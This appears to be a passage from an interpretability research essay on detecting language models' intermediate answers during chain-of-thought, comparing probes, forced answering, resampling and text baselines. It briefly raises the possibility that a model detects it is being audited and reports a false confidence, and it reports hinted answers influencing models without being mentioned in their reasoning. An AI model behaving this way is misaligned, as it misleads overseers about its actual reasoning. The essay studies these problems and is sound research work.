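Strong signals need far fewer examples. Han and colleagues' probes predicted the next candidate with 96.6% accuracy using only 353 chains. The Gemma probes reached 86% at the end of the chain after training on 333 questions, which implies a δ of about 4.4 under the isotropic formula. With the same training set, a signal half as strong earlier in the chain would have given about 62%. That is more than five standard errors above chance, so the author would have seen it. A signal a quarter as strong would have given 53%, which is easy to mistake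 for no signal, although a probe with unlimited training data could have reached 71%.

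## The training label may not match the belief

Training a probe requires a label for every activation, but there is no record of which answer a model favours halfway through its chain of thought. Sosis points out that if there were, it isn't clear why anyone would need the probes. Researchers instead train on substitute labels. If these often differ from the answer the model favours, a probe may fail even when the activations contain the belief.

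### Four labels for one chain

Suppose a model is working on the cyclist question, where the correct answer is B (20 km/h). It first calculates 20 km/h. Then it raises the possibility that the question is only about the second stretch, calculates 21.6 km/h for that, and answers C (22 km/h) instead. In the table, we assume we know which answer the model favours at each point, which nobody would know for a real model.

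| Tokens | What the model writes | Favoured answer | Gold answer | Final answer | Forced answer | Resampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | The total distance and time | None yet | B | C | B | 80% B, 20% C |
| 21–60 | The average speed is 20 km/h | B | B | C | B | 80% B, 20% C |
| 61–80 | Maybe the question means the last 18 km | B | B | C | A | 25% B, 75% C |
| 81–100 | That speed is about 22 km/h | C | B | C | C | 2% B, 98% C |

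The gold answer is the wrong label for the last 20 tokens, after the model has switched to C. The final answer is the wrong label for 60 tokens, from when the model settles on B until it switches. Forced answering gives the wrong label at tokens 61–80 because the interrupted model has just written "18 km" and picks the option with that number. Resampling is also wrong at these tokens because most continuations will end in C, although the model still favours B. For the first 20 tokens, all four labels name an answer when the model doesn't have one.

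If the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one, the gold and final answers would be the same, but both would be incorrect labels for its belief before the switch. Han and colleagues kept only correct chains, which makes the two labels identical but doesn't prevent this error.

### How much a wrong label costs

With two options, it is easy to calculate how much a wrong label lowers a probe's score. Let a be the probability that the probe reads the favoured answer correctly, and c the probability that the label matches the favoured answer. If the two kinds of error are independent,

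measured accuracy = ½ + (a − ½)(2c − 1)

The Gemma experiment used gold answers as labels, and the model answered about 86% of the questions correctly. If the model favoured its final answer throughout, c is 0.86 and 2c − 1 is 0.72. A probe that read the favoured answer with 70% accuracy would then score about 64% against those labels.

Wrong labels also make training harder, because they move the averages of the two classes closer together by the same factor. For the averaging probe, the 333 training questions would be only as useful as about 333 × 0.72², or 170, correctly labeled ones. In the earlier example with 5,000 noisy dimensions and a δ of 2, the two effects together lower the expected score from 60% to about 55%. Gold labels could therefore have helped hide a weak signal in the Gemma experiment, but not a strong one.

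The same formula applies when a model's belief changes before its final answer. If one chain in five ends in an answer other than the one the model currently favours, a probe that reads the current belief perfectly still scores 80% against the final answer. The score falls to 50% only if the current belief carries no information about the final answer.

Final answers are also less misleading over many chains than in a single one. Suppose 80% of the chains that reach states like the one at token 40 end in B. Their activations at that point are then labelled B 80% of the time, and a probe minimises its average loss by giving B a probability of 80%. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter et al., 2026) proves a general version of this for labels that mark the final answer as right or wrong. The ideal probe outputs the resampled success rate,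 averaged over all prefixes with the same activations.

A probe trained on final answers can detect a belief that the model later abandons. This may have happened when Boppana and colleagues' probe first predicted the Python 2 answer, then changed its prediction along with the text.

### Forced answers and favourite letters

Sosis hoped that forced answers would be a more accurate training signal than final answers, so he trained linear probes to predict the model's answer when he cut the chain after each sentence. This looked promising at first because the probes generally had a lower test loss than those trained on final answers. Their readings also often split into two groups that came together abruptly partway through the chain, as one might expect from models updating a belief.

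The cause turned out to be the models' bias toward certain letters, which was stronger in the smaller models. Sometimes the favored letter depended on how many sentences the model had written. In one of Sosis's plots, the part with two groups was the first sentence of the chain.

For example, a model forced to choose between B and C might pick C on 70% of questions after the first sentence, and B on 70% after the second. A probe that detects only which sentence an activation comes from, and nothing about the question, can then predict the forced answer 70% of the time. Its loss is 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing. When Sosis trained the probes on a subset of the data without these biases, most of the effect disappeared, and the results looked much like those for final answers.

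Forced answers may still work as a label despite this failure. The Qwen1.5 models could rarely work out the answer partway through the arithmetic, so without the bias there was little for a probe to learn. DeepSeek-R1's forced answers on MMLU-Redux would be a fairer test, because they often matched the final answer early.

*Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) uses a stricter label. A prefix counts as positive only if a separate answer reader gives the gold answer there with a certainty of at least 0.85, where

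certainty = 1 − H(p) / log K

H(p) is the entropy of the reader's probabilities and K is the number of options. With three options, the rule requires a probability of about 97% on the gold answer. It excludes lucky guesses, but it gives a confident wrong belief the same label as no belief. In the cyclist example, tokens 81–100 would count as negative even though the model firmly favours C.

### Resampled answers

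*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) uses the most detailed form of resampling. At each token of a chain, it tries the most likely alternative tokens, generates continuations from each, and weights their final answers by the probability of the alternative. In GPT-3.5, the model's confidence in an answer sometimes went from low to high at a single token. But analysing one chain takes millions of tokens, so labelling 500 questions would take around a billion tokens.

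In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Llama 3.2 3B and found a real chain much like the invented one. In the problem, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model has to find the profit or loss at 25.75. The book's cost is 25.00, so the correct answer is B, a 3% profit. The model worked out the cost correctly but then began to "calculate the loss". At the word "loss", the resampled distribution shifted sharply from B to D, a 3% loss, which became the final answer. Steering worked fairly well up to that word but almost never after it.

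This switch came from sampling a single word, so a probe trained to predict the final answer would be wrong before the switch even if it read the model's current belief perfectly.

Zur and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the whole resampled distribution from a single Llama activation, using ten questions. At layer 8, the average KL divergence from the true distribution was 0.11, compared with 1.53 for always predicting equal probabilities. Probes on Gemma 2 2B's activations for the same text reached 0.19. They think the gap between the two models may mean that Llama's activations contain information about its future choices beyond what is in the text.

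However, they held out individual tokens rather than whole questions, so a probe can do well by recognising which part of a familiar chain a token comes from. The Gemma probes have the same advantage, so the comparison is more informative than the 0.11 alone. But with ten questions, the gap could also reflect differences between the two models, such as their size.

*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) applied linear probes to activations from only the ends of sentences. The probes predicted the probability of a later behaviour imperfectly, but much better than guessing the average. Resampled labels can therefore be used to train probes, although these probes predicted behaviours rather than which of several answers a model favours.

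### Letters and contents

A label can also give the right answer in a form that the model isn't using. *exploring belief states in llm chains of thought* includes a question about which gas makes up most of the atmosphere, with oxygen as answer A and nitrogen as answer B. Halfway through its reasoning, a model may represent "nitrogen" without representing "B". If a researcher swaps the options, the same representation of nitrogen should be labeled A. A linear probe trained equally on both orders would need a positive weight on that representation for one order and a negative weight for the other, so the best weight is zero, and adding more questions with shuffled options doesn't solve this.

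A reader that scores each candidate's own representation avoids the problem. In its simplest form, it multiplies the activation h by a vector aₖ for candidate k:

score(k) = h · aₖ

If h is (0.9, 0.1) and the vectors for nitrogen and oxygen are (1, 0) and (0, 1), nitrogen scores 0.9 and oxygen scores 0.1, whichever is listed first. The same rule works for a law question with different candidates. The reader that Han and colleagues used also compares activations with candidate vectors, but it learns how to match them. This approach works only if the candidates' vectors are clearly different, and those of options with similar meanings may not be.

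In the Gemma experiment, the connection between the favoured answer and the label was even less direct. The post describes a choice between A and B, but the prompt in its appendix labels the options "FIRST ANSWER" and "SECOND ANSWER" and instructs the model to end with YES if answer A is correct and NO if it isn't. A model that favours nitrogen has to work out that nitrogen is the second answer, so answer A is wrong and it should write NO, but it doesn't need to do any of this until it writes the last word.

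Letter labels sometimes work, though. On questions from 57 subjects, Boppana and colleagues' attention probes predicted DeepSeek-R1's final letter early, so that model's activations must contain information about the letter itself. Sosis's probes for the numerical value of the answer also mostly failed, so letter labels can't be the only reason his searches found so little.

Another possibility is that the model marks the options themselves, with the last token of each option carrying a score for how good that option is. *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because such a score can depend only on the option and the text before it. If a question asks for the largest of 18, 20 and 22, the activation at 18 can't reflect the larger numbers that follow.

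The answer options come before the chain of thought, so their activations stay the same while the model reasons. Those activations could hold a first impression, but not a later change in the model's belief from B to C.

### Right or wrong instead of A or B

The label "correct" means the same thing on every question. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether the intermediate answer a model has just written is correct. They started a new chunk of the chain wherever words like "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the known correct answer. In the cyclist example, the activation after "20 km/h" would get the label "correct" and the one after "22 km/h" would get "incorrect", so the labels would still be right even though the model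 changed its mind.

For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the AUC was 0.82 on grade-school maths, 0.84 on the harder MATH benchmark and 0.67 on logic questions. The search over probe sizes selected a linear probe for many combinations of model and dataset.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a probe can predict correctness before the model writes the answer, by labeling each paragraph by whether the next intermediate answer was correct. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk and 79% at its peak. But about 77% of the model's intermediate answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would be about as accurate as the probe at its peak. The researchers gave more weight to the rarer incorrect answers during training, which discourages this guessing but makes accuracy hard to interpret. The AUC, which doesn't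 depend on how common correct answers are, also rose as the answer approached.

When the model was stopped at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be correct, it used about 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. The probe's ratings are therefore useful, but they may partly reflect how hard the question is, since models write more wrong answers on hard questions. The ratings also don't show which answer the model favours when the probe rates the written answer as wrong.

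Subhnil and colleagues studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard maths problems, using three labels:

- whether the final answer was correct
- the share of sampled continuations that reached the correct answer (the success rate)
- the step at which the chain lost its last realistic chance of recovering

They define the last of these with the best success rate at the current step or any later one:

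best reachable value at step t = the largest success rate from step t onwards

The chain loses recovery at the first step where this value is 0.1 or less. For example, if the success rates at five steps are 0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0, this happens at step 4. The dip at step 2 doesn't count because the rate rises again afterwards.

Subhnil and colleagues applied a probe trained on final correctness to the end of each failed chain. In the 8B model, the probe gave at least a 50% chance of being correct to 81% of the chains that had become unrecoverable partway through, but to only 47% of those that stayed recoverable at every step tested. Perhaps a chain that has settled on an answer looks much the same whether the answer is right or wrong, while a recoverable chain still shows signs of uncertainty.

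Another probe, trained on the success rates of failed chains, tended to rank lost and recoverable chains in the opposite order. Given a random pair with one of each, the first probe scored the lost chain higher 76% of the time, and the second 40% of the time. Both probes read the same layers of the same model, but they also differed in their attention and training schedule, so the labels may not be the only cause of the reversal.

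Probes trained to find the step where recovery was lost did no better than a rule that always picks the same relative position in the chain. In the 4B model, the probes came within two steps of the right one 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the rule. Subhnil and colleagues mainly suspect noisy labels, because they estimated each success rate from only 4 to 16 continuations. When they relabelled 815 chains using more continuations, 84 changed to a different type of failure.

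### Readers without answer labels

A method that needs no answer labels would avoid the choice among these substitutes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool called the Jacobian lens to find representations that a model is ready to put into words. The lens measures an activation's average causal effect on the model's later output across many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). In the cyclist example, it might reveal "20" while the model is still writing about minutes, without any training on which answers the model chose.

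Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that these representations affect Claude's performance on reasoning tasks even though they are smaller than other representations. If they include intermediate beliefs, this would fit the weak-signal explanation, and an ordinary probe could need many questions to find them.

But imminent mentions are as much a problem for the lens as for a probe, because the lens should also detect "18" just before the model writes "18 km/h is too slow". To use the lens to find intermediate beliefs, a researcher would still have to check its readings at tokens where the next candidate the model mentions differs from the answer it goes on to give.

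## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

All six explanations predict that a linear probe on single tokens will fail, so another such failure can't help choose between them. Choosing requires tests where their predictions differ. Several are practical with open-weight models, and most can use activations from a single set of runs.

### Predictions

The table assumes that a linear probe stays near chance halfway through the chain of thought, and that only one explanation is true. Within a row, explanations with the same letter predict the same result.

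| Test | Spread over tokens | Formed late | Masked by next mention | Weak signal | Too few questions | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe instead of linear probe | Better (a) | Near chance (b) | Better (a) | Better (a) | Better (a) | Near chance (b) |
| Separate probe for each position | Better if the direction changes with position | No better (a) | No better (a) | Worse (b) | Worse (b) | No better (a) |
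| Ten times as many training questions | No better (a) | No better (a) | Slightly better (b) | Slightly better (b) | Much better | No better (a) |
| Planted signal of moderate strength | Found (a) | Found (a) | Found (a) | Found (a) | Missed | Found (a) |
| Second target: final-answer accuracy far from any mention | No better (a) | No better (a) | Better | No better (a) | No better (a) | No better (a) |
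| Forced answering and resampling at the same prefix | Both give the final answer (a) | Only resampling does, or both (a) if the model can compute the answer on demand | Both (a) | Both (a) | Both (a) | Both often differ from the label |
| Attention probe against a text-only reader | Probe ahead (a) | Level (b) | Probe ahead (a) | Probe ahead (a) | Probe ahead (a) | Level (b) |
| One activation patched into a prompt without the question | Usually no effect (a) | No effect (a) | Raises the next candidate | Slightly raises the favoured answer | Strongly raises the favoured answer (b) | Strongly raises the favoured answer (b) |

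The last row uses patching because steering needs a direction to push along, and a failed probe doesn't supply one. Steering is more useful after a probe succeeds, to test whether the model uses what the probe reads.

Where two explanations share a letter, a further test can separate them:

| Explanations that look alike | Further test | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Spread and weak | Accuracy of the most confident single-token readings | Very high if a few tokens hold the whole answer, only slightly raised if every token holds a trace |
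| Spread and computed on demand | The same attention probe, trained on a combination of facts the model doesn't need | Much less accurate than on the final answer if the model stored the answer, about as accurate if the probe does the combining |
| Late and wrong label | New probes trained on forced answers, or on the content of the options instead of their letters | Accuracy rises only if the label was wrong |
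| Weak and too few questions | Planted signal | The probe misses it only if there are too few questions |
| Masked and weak | Final-answer accuracy far from any mention | Accuracy rises only if the next mention was in the way |
| Too few questions and wrong label | More training questions | Accuracy rises only if there were too few |

In practice explanations can combine, most likely a weak signal with too few questions.

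### Forced answering beside a probe

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) intervened on the chain of thought by adding mistakes to it or paraphrasing it, then tested how models' predictions changed. Forced answering is an intervention that cuts the chain short.

The wording used to cut off the reasoning affects how often the model immediately answers with one of the four letters. For DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues chose the wording that produced a letter most often. It ended the reasoning and began the answer in the format the question had asked for, so the model only had to write the letter. They recorded a letter's score only if the letter was among the 20 most likely next tokens, so a very unlikely option could have no score.

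Suppose forced answering gives B after "30 km in 90 minutes", while a linear probe fails at every token up to that point. At least three explanations would produce the same forced answer. The model may have stored B at a few tokens, where attention can find it but the probe can't. It may hold B at every token, too weakly for the probe to detect but strongly enough for attention to recover by adding across tokens. Or it may have done the division only when the interruption required a speed.

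Two controls would narrow down the explanations. The first forces an answer with no chain of thought. If the model does equally well without it, the first half of the chain contributed nothing to the forced answer. The second interrupts the model with a question it had no reason to consider, such as whether the cyclist rode more than 25 km. If the model answers equally easy questions of this kind as reliably as the original one, forced answering mainly measures what the model can work out from the text, and the model's success on the original question is poor evidence of a stored answer.

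Boppana and colleagues compared their best attention probe with forced answering at each point in the chain. Here an answer is right if it matches the one the model eventually gives:

| Model and questions | Probe and forced answer |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | Early on, the forced answer is right more often when the two disagree. The difference shrinks as the chain goes on. |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | Both are wrong 40% of the time at the start. The forced answer is right slightly more often when they disagree. |
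| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | The probe is right more often when they disagree. |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | Both being wrong is the most common outcome until the end. The forced answer is right more often when they disagree. |

The first row suggests that even a good attention probe misses something DeepSeek-R1 can use early in the chain, though the model may be computing it on the spot. The third row shows that forced answering isn't an upper limit on what a probe can find. The GPQA-Diamond results are weaker evidence because the probes were trained on MMLU-Redux and may have transferred badly, as Boppana and colleagues suggest for GPT-OSS.

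High agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that they detect the same belief. If the probe is right 85% of the time and the forced answer 88%, they will agree on about 75% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Questions where the forced answer differs from the eventual one are the informative cases. If the probe gives the forced answer on these questions, the two methods probably detect the same temporary preference. If it gives the eventual answer, they are measuring different things.

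In the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the probe was more accurate than forced answering. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, the two were similarly accurate in the first half of the chain, but then forced answering got worse while the probe improved.

These models were probably not losing their answers just before giving them. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the forced answer depends too much on whatever the model is computing at that moment, so it is plausible but not what the model believes. A model interrupted while checking 18 km/h might answer A for that reason. Dalton found a similar dip in addition problems, although there the forced answers recovered near the end. The probe also has an advantage because it is trained on thousands of final answers, while forced answering involves no training. A failed forced answer therefore doesn't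 prove that an answer forms late.

### Belief curves and interruption

If we interrupt a model after every step of its chain of thought and ask how confident it is in the answer, we can plot how its belief changes. Sondej and colleagues did this at different points in the chain for a logical problem, hoping to learn which parts influence the answer and which are only there to sound plausible.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, drew such curves for eight models on five multiple-choice datasets. Most of the questions required "soft reasoning", such as common sense, where a chain of thought usually brings little or no gain in accuracy. After each step, they added an instruction to answer based on the reasoning so far and recorded

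cᵢ = p(final answer | question, first i steps)

The starting value c₀ is the model's confidence before any reasoning. The three kinds of model behaved differently:

| Kind of model | How often the answer changed between start and end | Typical curve |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 25% | Flat, except on hard questions such as GPQA |
| Trained to reason with reinforcement learning | 24% | Mixed: often flat in Qwen3-32B, more movement in QwQ-32B |
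| Trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | Rising, often with a sharp jump near the end |

Lewis-Lim and colleagues interpret the late jump as a sign that the imitation models needed the whole chain to reach their answer. These models also started out more uncertain, which is consistent with that interpretation. But Boppana and colleagues found the probe well ahead of forced answering in one of these models, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version, although on different questions. Part of the late jump could therefore occur because the models answer poorly when interrupted and better once their reasoning is complete. A probe trained on the same chains would show whether the answer was readable before the jump.

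A rising confidence curve also doesn't mean that the model reached its answer for the reasons it wrote. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added hints, such as a professor's opinion, to some questions and selected cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In two of the imitation models, confidence in the hinted answer often rose during the chain of thought even though the model never wrote that it had used the hint.

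The main objection to all these curves is that interruption may change the state it is meant to measure. *exploring belief states in llm chains of thought* raises one version of this objection, that a model could detect that it is being audited and report a plausible confidence whatever its real state. A simpler version, which requires no deception, is that the model has to continue from text it would not have written, in a situation that may have been rare in training.

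Mendi and Bent found direct evidence for the simpler version. Cutting Qwen3-8B's reasoning halfway changed many of its decisions to speak or stay silent, but replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Without reasoning, this model speaks almost every time, including in 98.9% of the cases where it should stay silent. Disrupting the format of the reasoning was enough to push it toward that default. The content had a modest effect too, since keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions back toward the original ones.

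The same control would work for answers. A researcher would force an answer once after the real prefix and once after filler of the same length, and count only the difference as an effect of the reasoning. Using two or three wordings for the interruption would show how much the result depends on the prompt. The researcher could also force an answer just before the model would have given its own. If the two answers differ, the method can't be trusted earlier in the chain.

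Resampling avoids unfamiliar text because the model just keeps writing. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, who built nine tasks for comparing methods of analysing chains of thought, point out that if a model is about to pick a random number from 1 to 100, one continuation can't show whether it leans toward low numbers. To label whether Qwen3-32B would soon stop reasoning, they generated 50 continuations per prefix and kept only the prefixes where at least 45 agreed. This gives reliable labels but removes the cases where the model is undecided, which matter most in a search for changing beliefs.

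Resampled continuations include all the reasoning still to come, so resampling works best alongside forced answering. If nearly all continuations end in B but the forced answer is a guess, the model probably still needs more reasoning to reach B. If the forced answer is confidently A while the continuations end in B, either later reasoning will change the model's answer or the interruption has distorted it. A probe trained on final answers can't distinguish these two possibilities by itself, because it is trained to predict B in both.

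A probe's readings can also be compared with the text without interrupting the model's reasoning. Boppana and colleagues had another model mark each step where DeepSeek-R1's text showed backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation. These steps were about half as common in chains where the probe's confidence was high throughout (0.020 per step, against 0.045 in the others). Easy questions could explain both the high confidence and the lower rate, so stronger evidence would come from readings that changed at the same points as the text. Results on this timing were inconsistent across models and datasets, and they depended heavily on how many steps apart two changes could be and still count as a match.

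### Text-only baselines

A model computes its activations from text, so a probe that reads them can be compared with a classifier that sees only the text. If the classifier does equally well, the probe has found nothing that the text doesn't already reveal. The probe's accuracy is then no evidence that the model has a belief, although it may still have one.

The baseline has to use the same text as the probe. Mendi and Bent used a classifier based on word frequencies in the conversation. This is a fair comparison for their probe before the chain of thought, which barely outperformed the baseline. It is less fair at the end of the chain, because the baseline's input did not include the reasons the model had written by then.

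A task from Ivanova and colleagues shows how much a matched baseline can change the interpretation of a probe's score. The prompt contained a professor's opinion, which was always correct, and each method had to tell from the chain of thought whether the model was following the professor or reasoning independently. The score is the share of positive cases detected times the share of negative cases detected, so guessing gives 0.25. On questions similar to the training set, a linear probe scored 0.66, well above chance, but a word-frequency classifier scored 0.65, so the probe's result is no reason to think the activations contained more information than the words did. On a different kind of question, about everyday physics, an attention probe scored 0.67 and the word classifier fell to 0.40, which is a reason to think the activations contained more.

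A probe can also use chain length to predict the answer. When Ivanova and colleagues tried to predict when Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning, longer prefixes were more likely to be near the end, so they balanced the two classes within each 500-token range of lengths, and for each prompt. Experiments on intermediate beliefs need the same control if a model tends to write longer chains before certain answers.

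A language model can serve as a stronger text reader, but what the comparison shows depends on its instructions. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read partial chains and predict the eventual answer. They told it not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet favour an option. They then compared how fast the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rose along the chain. The average difference between the two slopes was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond.

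This comparison shows that on easy questions the probe can predict the answer well before the text indicates one, but it can't show that the activations contain more than a capable reader could infer. Anyone who knows that nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere can predict a competent model's answer from the question alone. Adding a second reader who is allowed to solve the question would help measure how much of the probe's early accuracy comes from the answer being predictable in this way.

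Comparing a probe with a weak text reader makes the probe look better than it is. When Ivanova and colleagues had GPT-5.2 predict whether Qwen3-32B would soon stop reasoning, its answer was yes in at least 93% of the cases outside its tuning set, although yes was correct in only half of them. The word-frequency classifier did much better. It is safer to try several text readers and compare the probe with the best of them.

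Running the same probe on the model's first layers gives another baseline, because those layers hold nearly the same words before the model has processed them much. In DeepSeek-R1, probe accuracy jumps at layer 20, which suggests that most of it depended on what the model had computed by then. In GPT-OSS, probes already had some success in the first few layers. Boppana and colleagues also report that their DeepSeek-R1 probes beat chance while the model was still reading the question. The options came after the question, so any success before they appeared could not reflect a choice between them. A word-frequency classifier at the same positions would show whether the answers on some topics were more often a certain letter.

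### A new run of the Gemma experiment

A rerun could keep Gemma-3-27B and the two-option questions from MMLU-Pro so that its results could be compared with the original's. It would use 7,000 of the benchmark's roughly 12,000 questions, with 5,000 for training, 500 for choosing layers and settings, and 1,500 for testing. The correct option would come first in half of the questions. The prompt would call the options A and B throughout and ask for the letter at the end, whereas the original mixed "first answer", "answer A" and "yes". The model would run at temperature zero.

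The measurements would take place at six points fixed in advance: 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the way through the chain, and ten tokens before the end. Saving every fourth layer for chains of 260 tokens takes about 270 gigabytes, not counting the prompts. At each point, the researcher would apply:

- a linear probe trained for that point, a linear probe shared by all points, and an attention probe, all trained on the model's final answer
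- a word-frequency classifier on the same prefix, and the attention probe applied to the token vectors before the first layer
- forced answering with two wordings, after the real prefix and after filler
- resampling with 20 continuations, for 300 test questions at the three middle points (18,000 continuations in all)

The researcher would set the thresholds before looking at the test results. With 1,500 questions, a threshold of 54% accuracy is three standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. Three probes at six points make 18 tests, and the chance of at least one false detection among them is about 2%. If the model favours one letter, the threshold has to rise by as much as the accuracy of always guessing that letter exceeds 50%.

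Comparing a probe with a text reader on the same questions has its own standard error, approximately

√(share of questions where exactly one of them is right / number of questions)

If this share is 30%, the probe has to lead by 4.2 percentage points to be three standard errors ahead, and if it is 50%, as with two unrelated readers near chance, by 5.5 points.

Four further controls would make a failure interpretable:

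- **Planted signal.** The researcher adds a signal that a perfect linear probe would read with 69% accuracy. By the earlier learning curve, a probe trained on 5,000 questions should score about 59% on it, compared with 53% for one trained on 333. If the trained probe stays below 54%, a failure on the real activations means little.
- **Next mention.** The researcher records which option the model names next and how soon, then scores the final-answer probes separately where no option follows within 20 tokens.
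- **Unneeded combination.** On questions with at least two numbers, the attention probe learns to predict whether the first two add up to more than a typical sum.
- **Wrong answers.** If Gemma again gets 14% of questions wrong, the test set will contain about 210 of them. A probe that reads the model's choice should score above 50% against the final answer on these, while one that detects the correct option should score below 50%.

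Results from forced answering would count only if the forced answer, taken just before the model gave its own, matched the model's answer at least 95% of the time. Each attention probe would be trained three times from different starting weights. A run whose training loss didn't fall would count as failed, not as evidence that the answer is missing.

The next table uses invented numbers to show three patterns the experiment might produce halfway through the chain. Each number is the accuracy in predicting the final answer, unless the row is labeled otherwise.

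| Measurement (invented results) | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for this point | 54% | 52% | 55% |
| Its most confident tenth of readings | 88% | 55% | 63% |
| Attention probe | 84% | 60% | 66% |
| Best text-only reader | 61% | 60% | 51% |
| Forced answer | 86% | 63% | 88% |
| Most common resampled answer | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Linear probe on the planted signal | 59% | 59% | 59% |
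| Attention probe on the unneeded combination | 54% | 54% | 61% |

In pattern 1, the best explanation is that the model stores its answer whole at a few tokens. The linear probe barely passes the threshold, but its most confident readings are usually right, as they would be if the answer happened to be stored at the halfway token in about one question in ten. The attention probe scores far higher than the text reader and does poorly on the unneeded combination, so it probably isn't assembling the answer itself. The next step would be to steer at the tokens it weights most to see whether the final answer changes.

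Pattern 2 fits late formation. The attention probe's 60% is almost eight standard errors above guessing, but the text reader gets the same accuracy from the words alone, so the probe's result is not evidence of a belief beyond what the text reveals. A forced accuracy of 63% is expected if the model could give its eventual answer on about a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest. Resampling reaches 92% because it includes the second half of the reasoning. The planted signal rules out a moderately strong answer signal that the probe had too little data to learn, at least if that signal was stored in the same form as the planted one. Before accepting this interpretation, the researcher would check that both wordings of the forced answer gave similar results, because forcing an answer could distort it and produce the same pattern.

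Pattern 3 fits more than one explanation. The linear probe is above chance, and its most confident readings are only somewhat better than the rest, which suggests a faint signal. But it beats the text reader by only 4 points, and when both are this close to chance, a clear lead would take about 5.5. The attention probe is clearly ahead of the text reader, but it also predicts the unneeded combination fairly well, so it may be combining facts that the model has kept separate. The forced answer's 88% could come from the same faint signal, or the model could be calculating the answer only when forced to give one.

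More training questions would help little. If the signal is real and the noise is the same in every direction, the learning curve predicts 53% with 1,250 training questions, 54% with 2,500 and 55% with 5,000. A test on 1,500 questions can't reliably distinguish these scores. About 2,800 test questions at the halfway point would be enough to establish a 4-point lead over the text reader. The researcher could also use the earlier patching test, which moves single activations into a prompt without the question and needs no trained probe.
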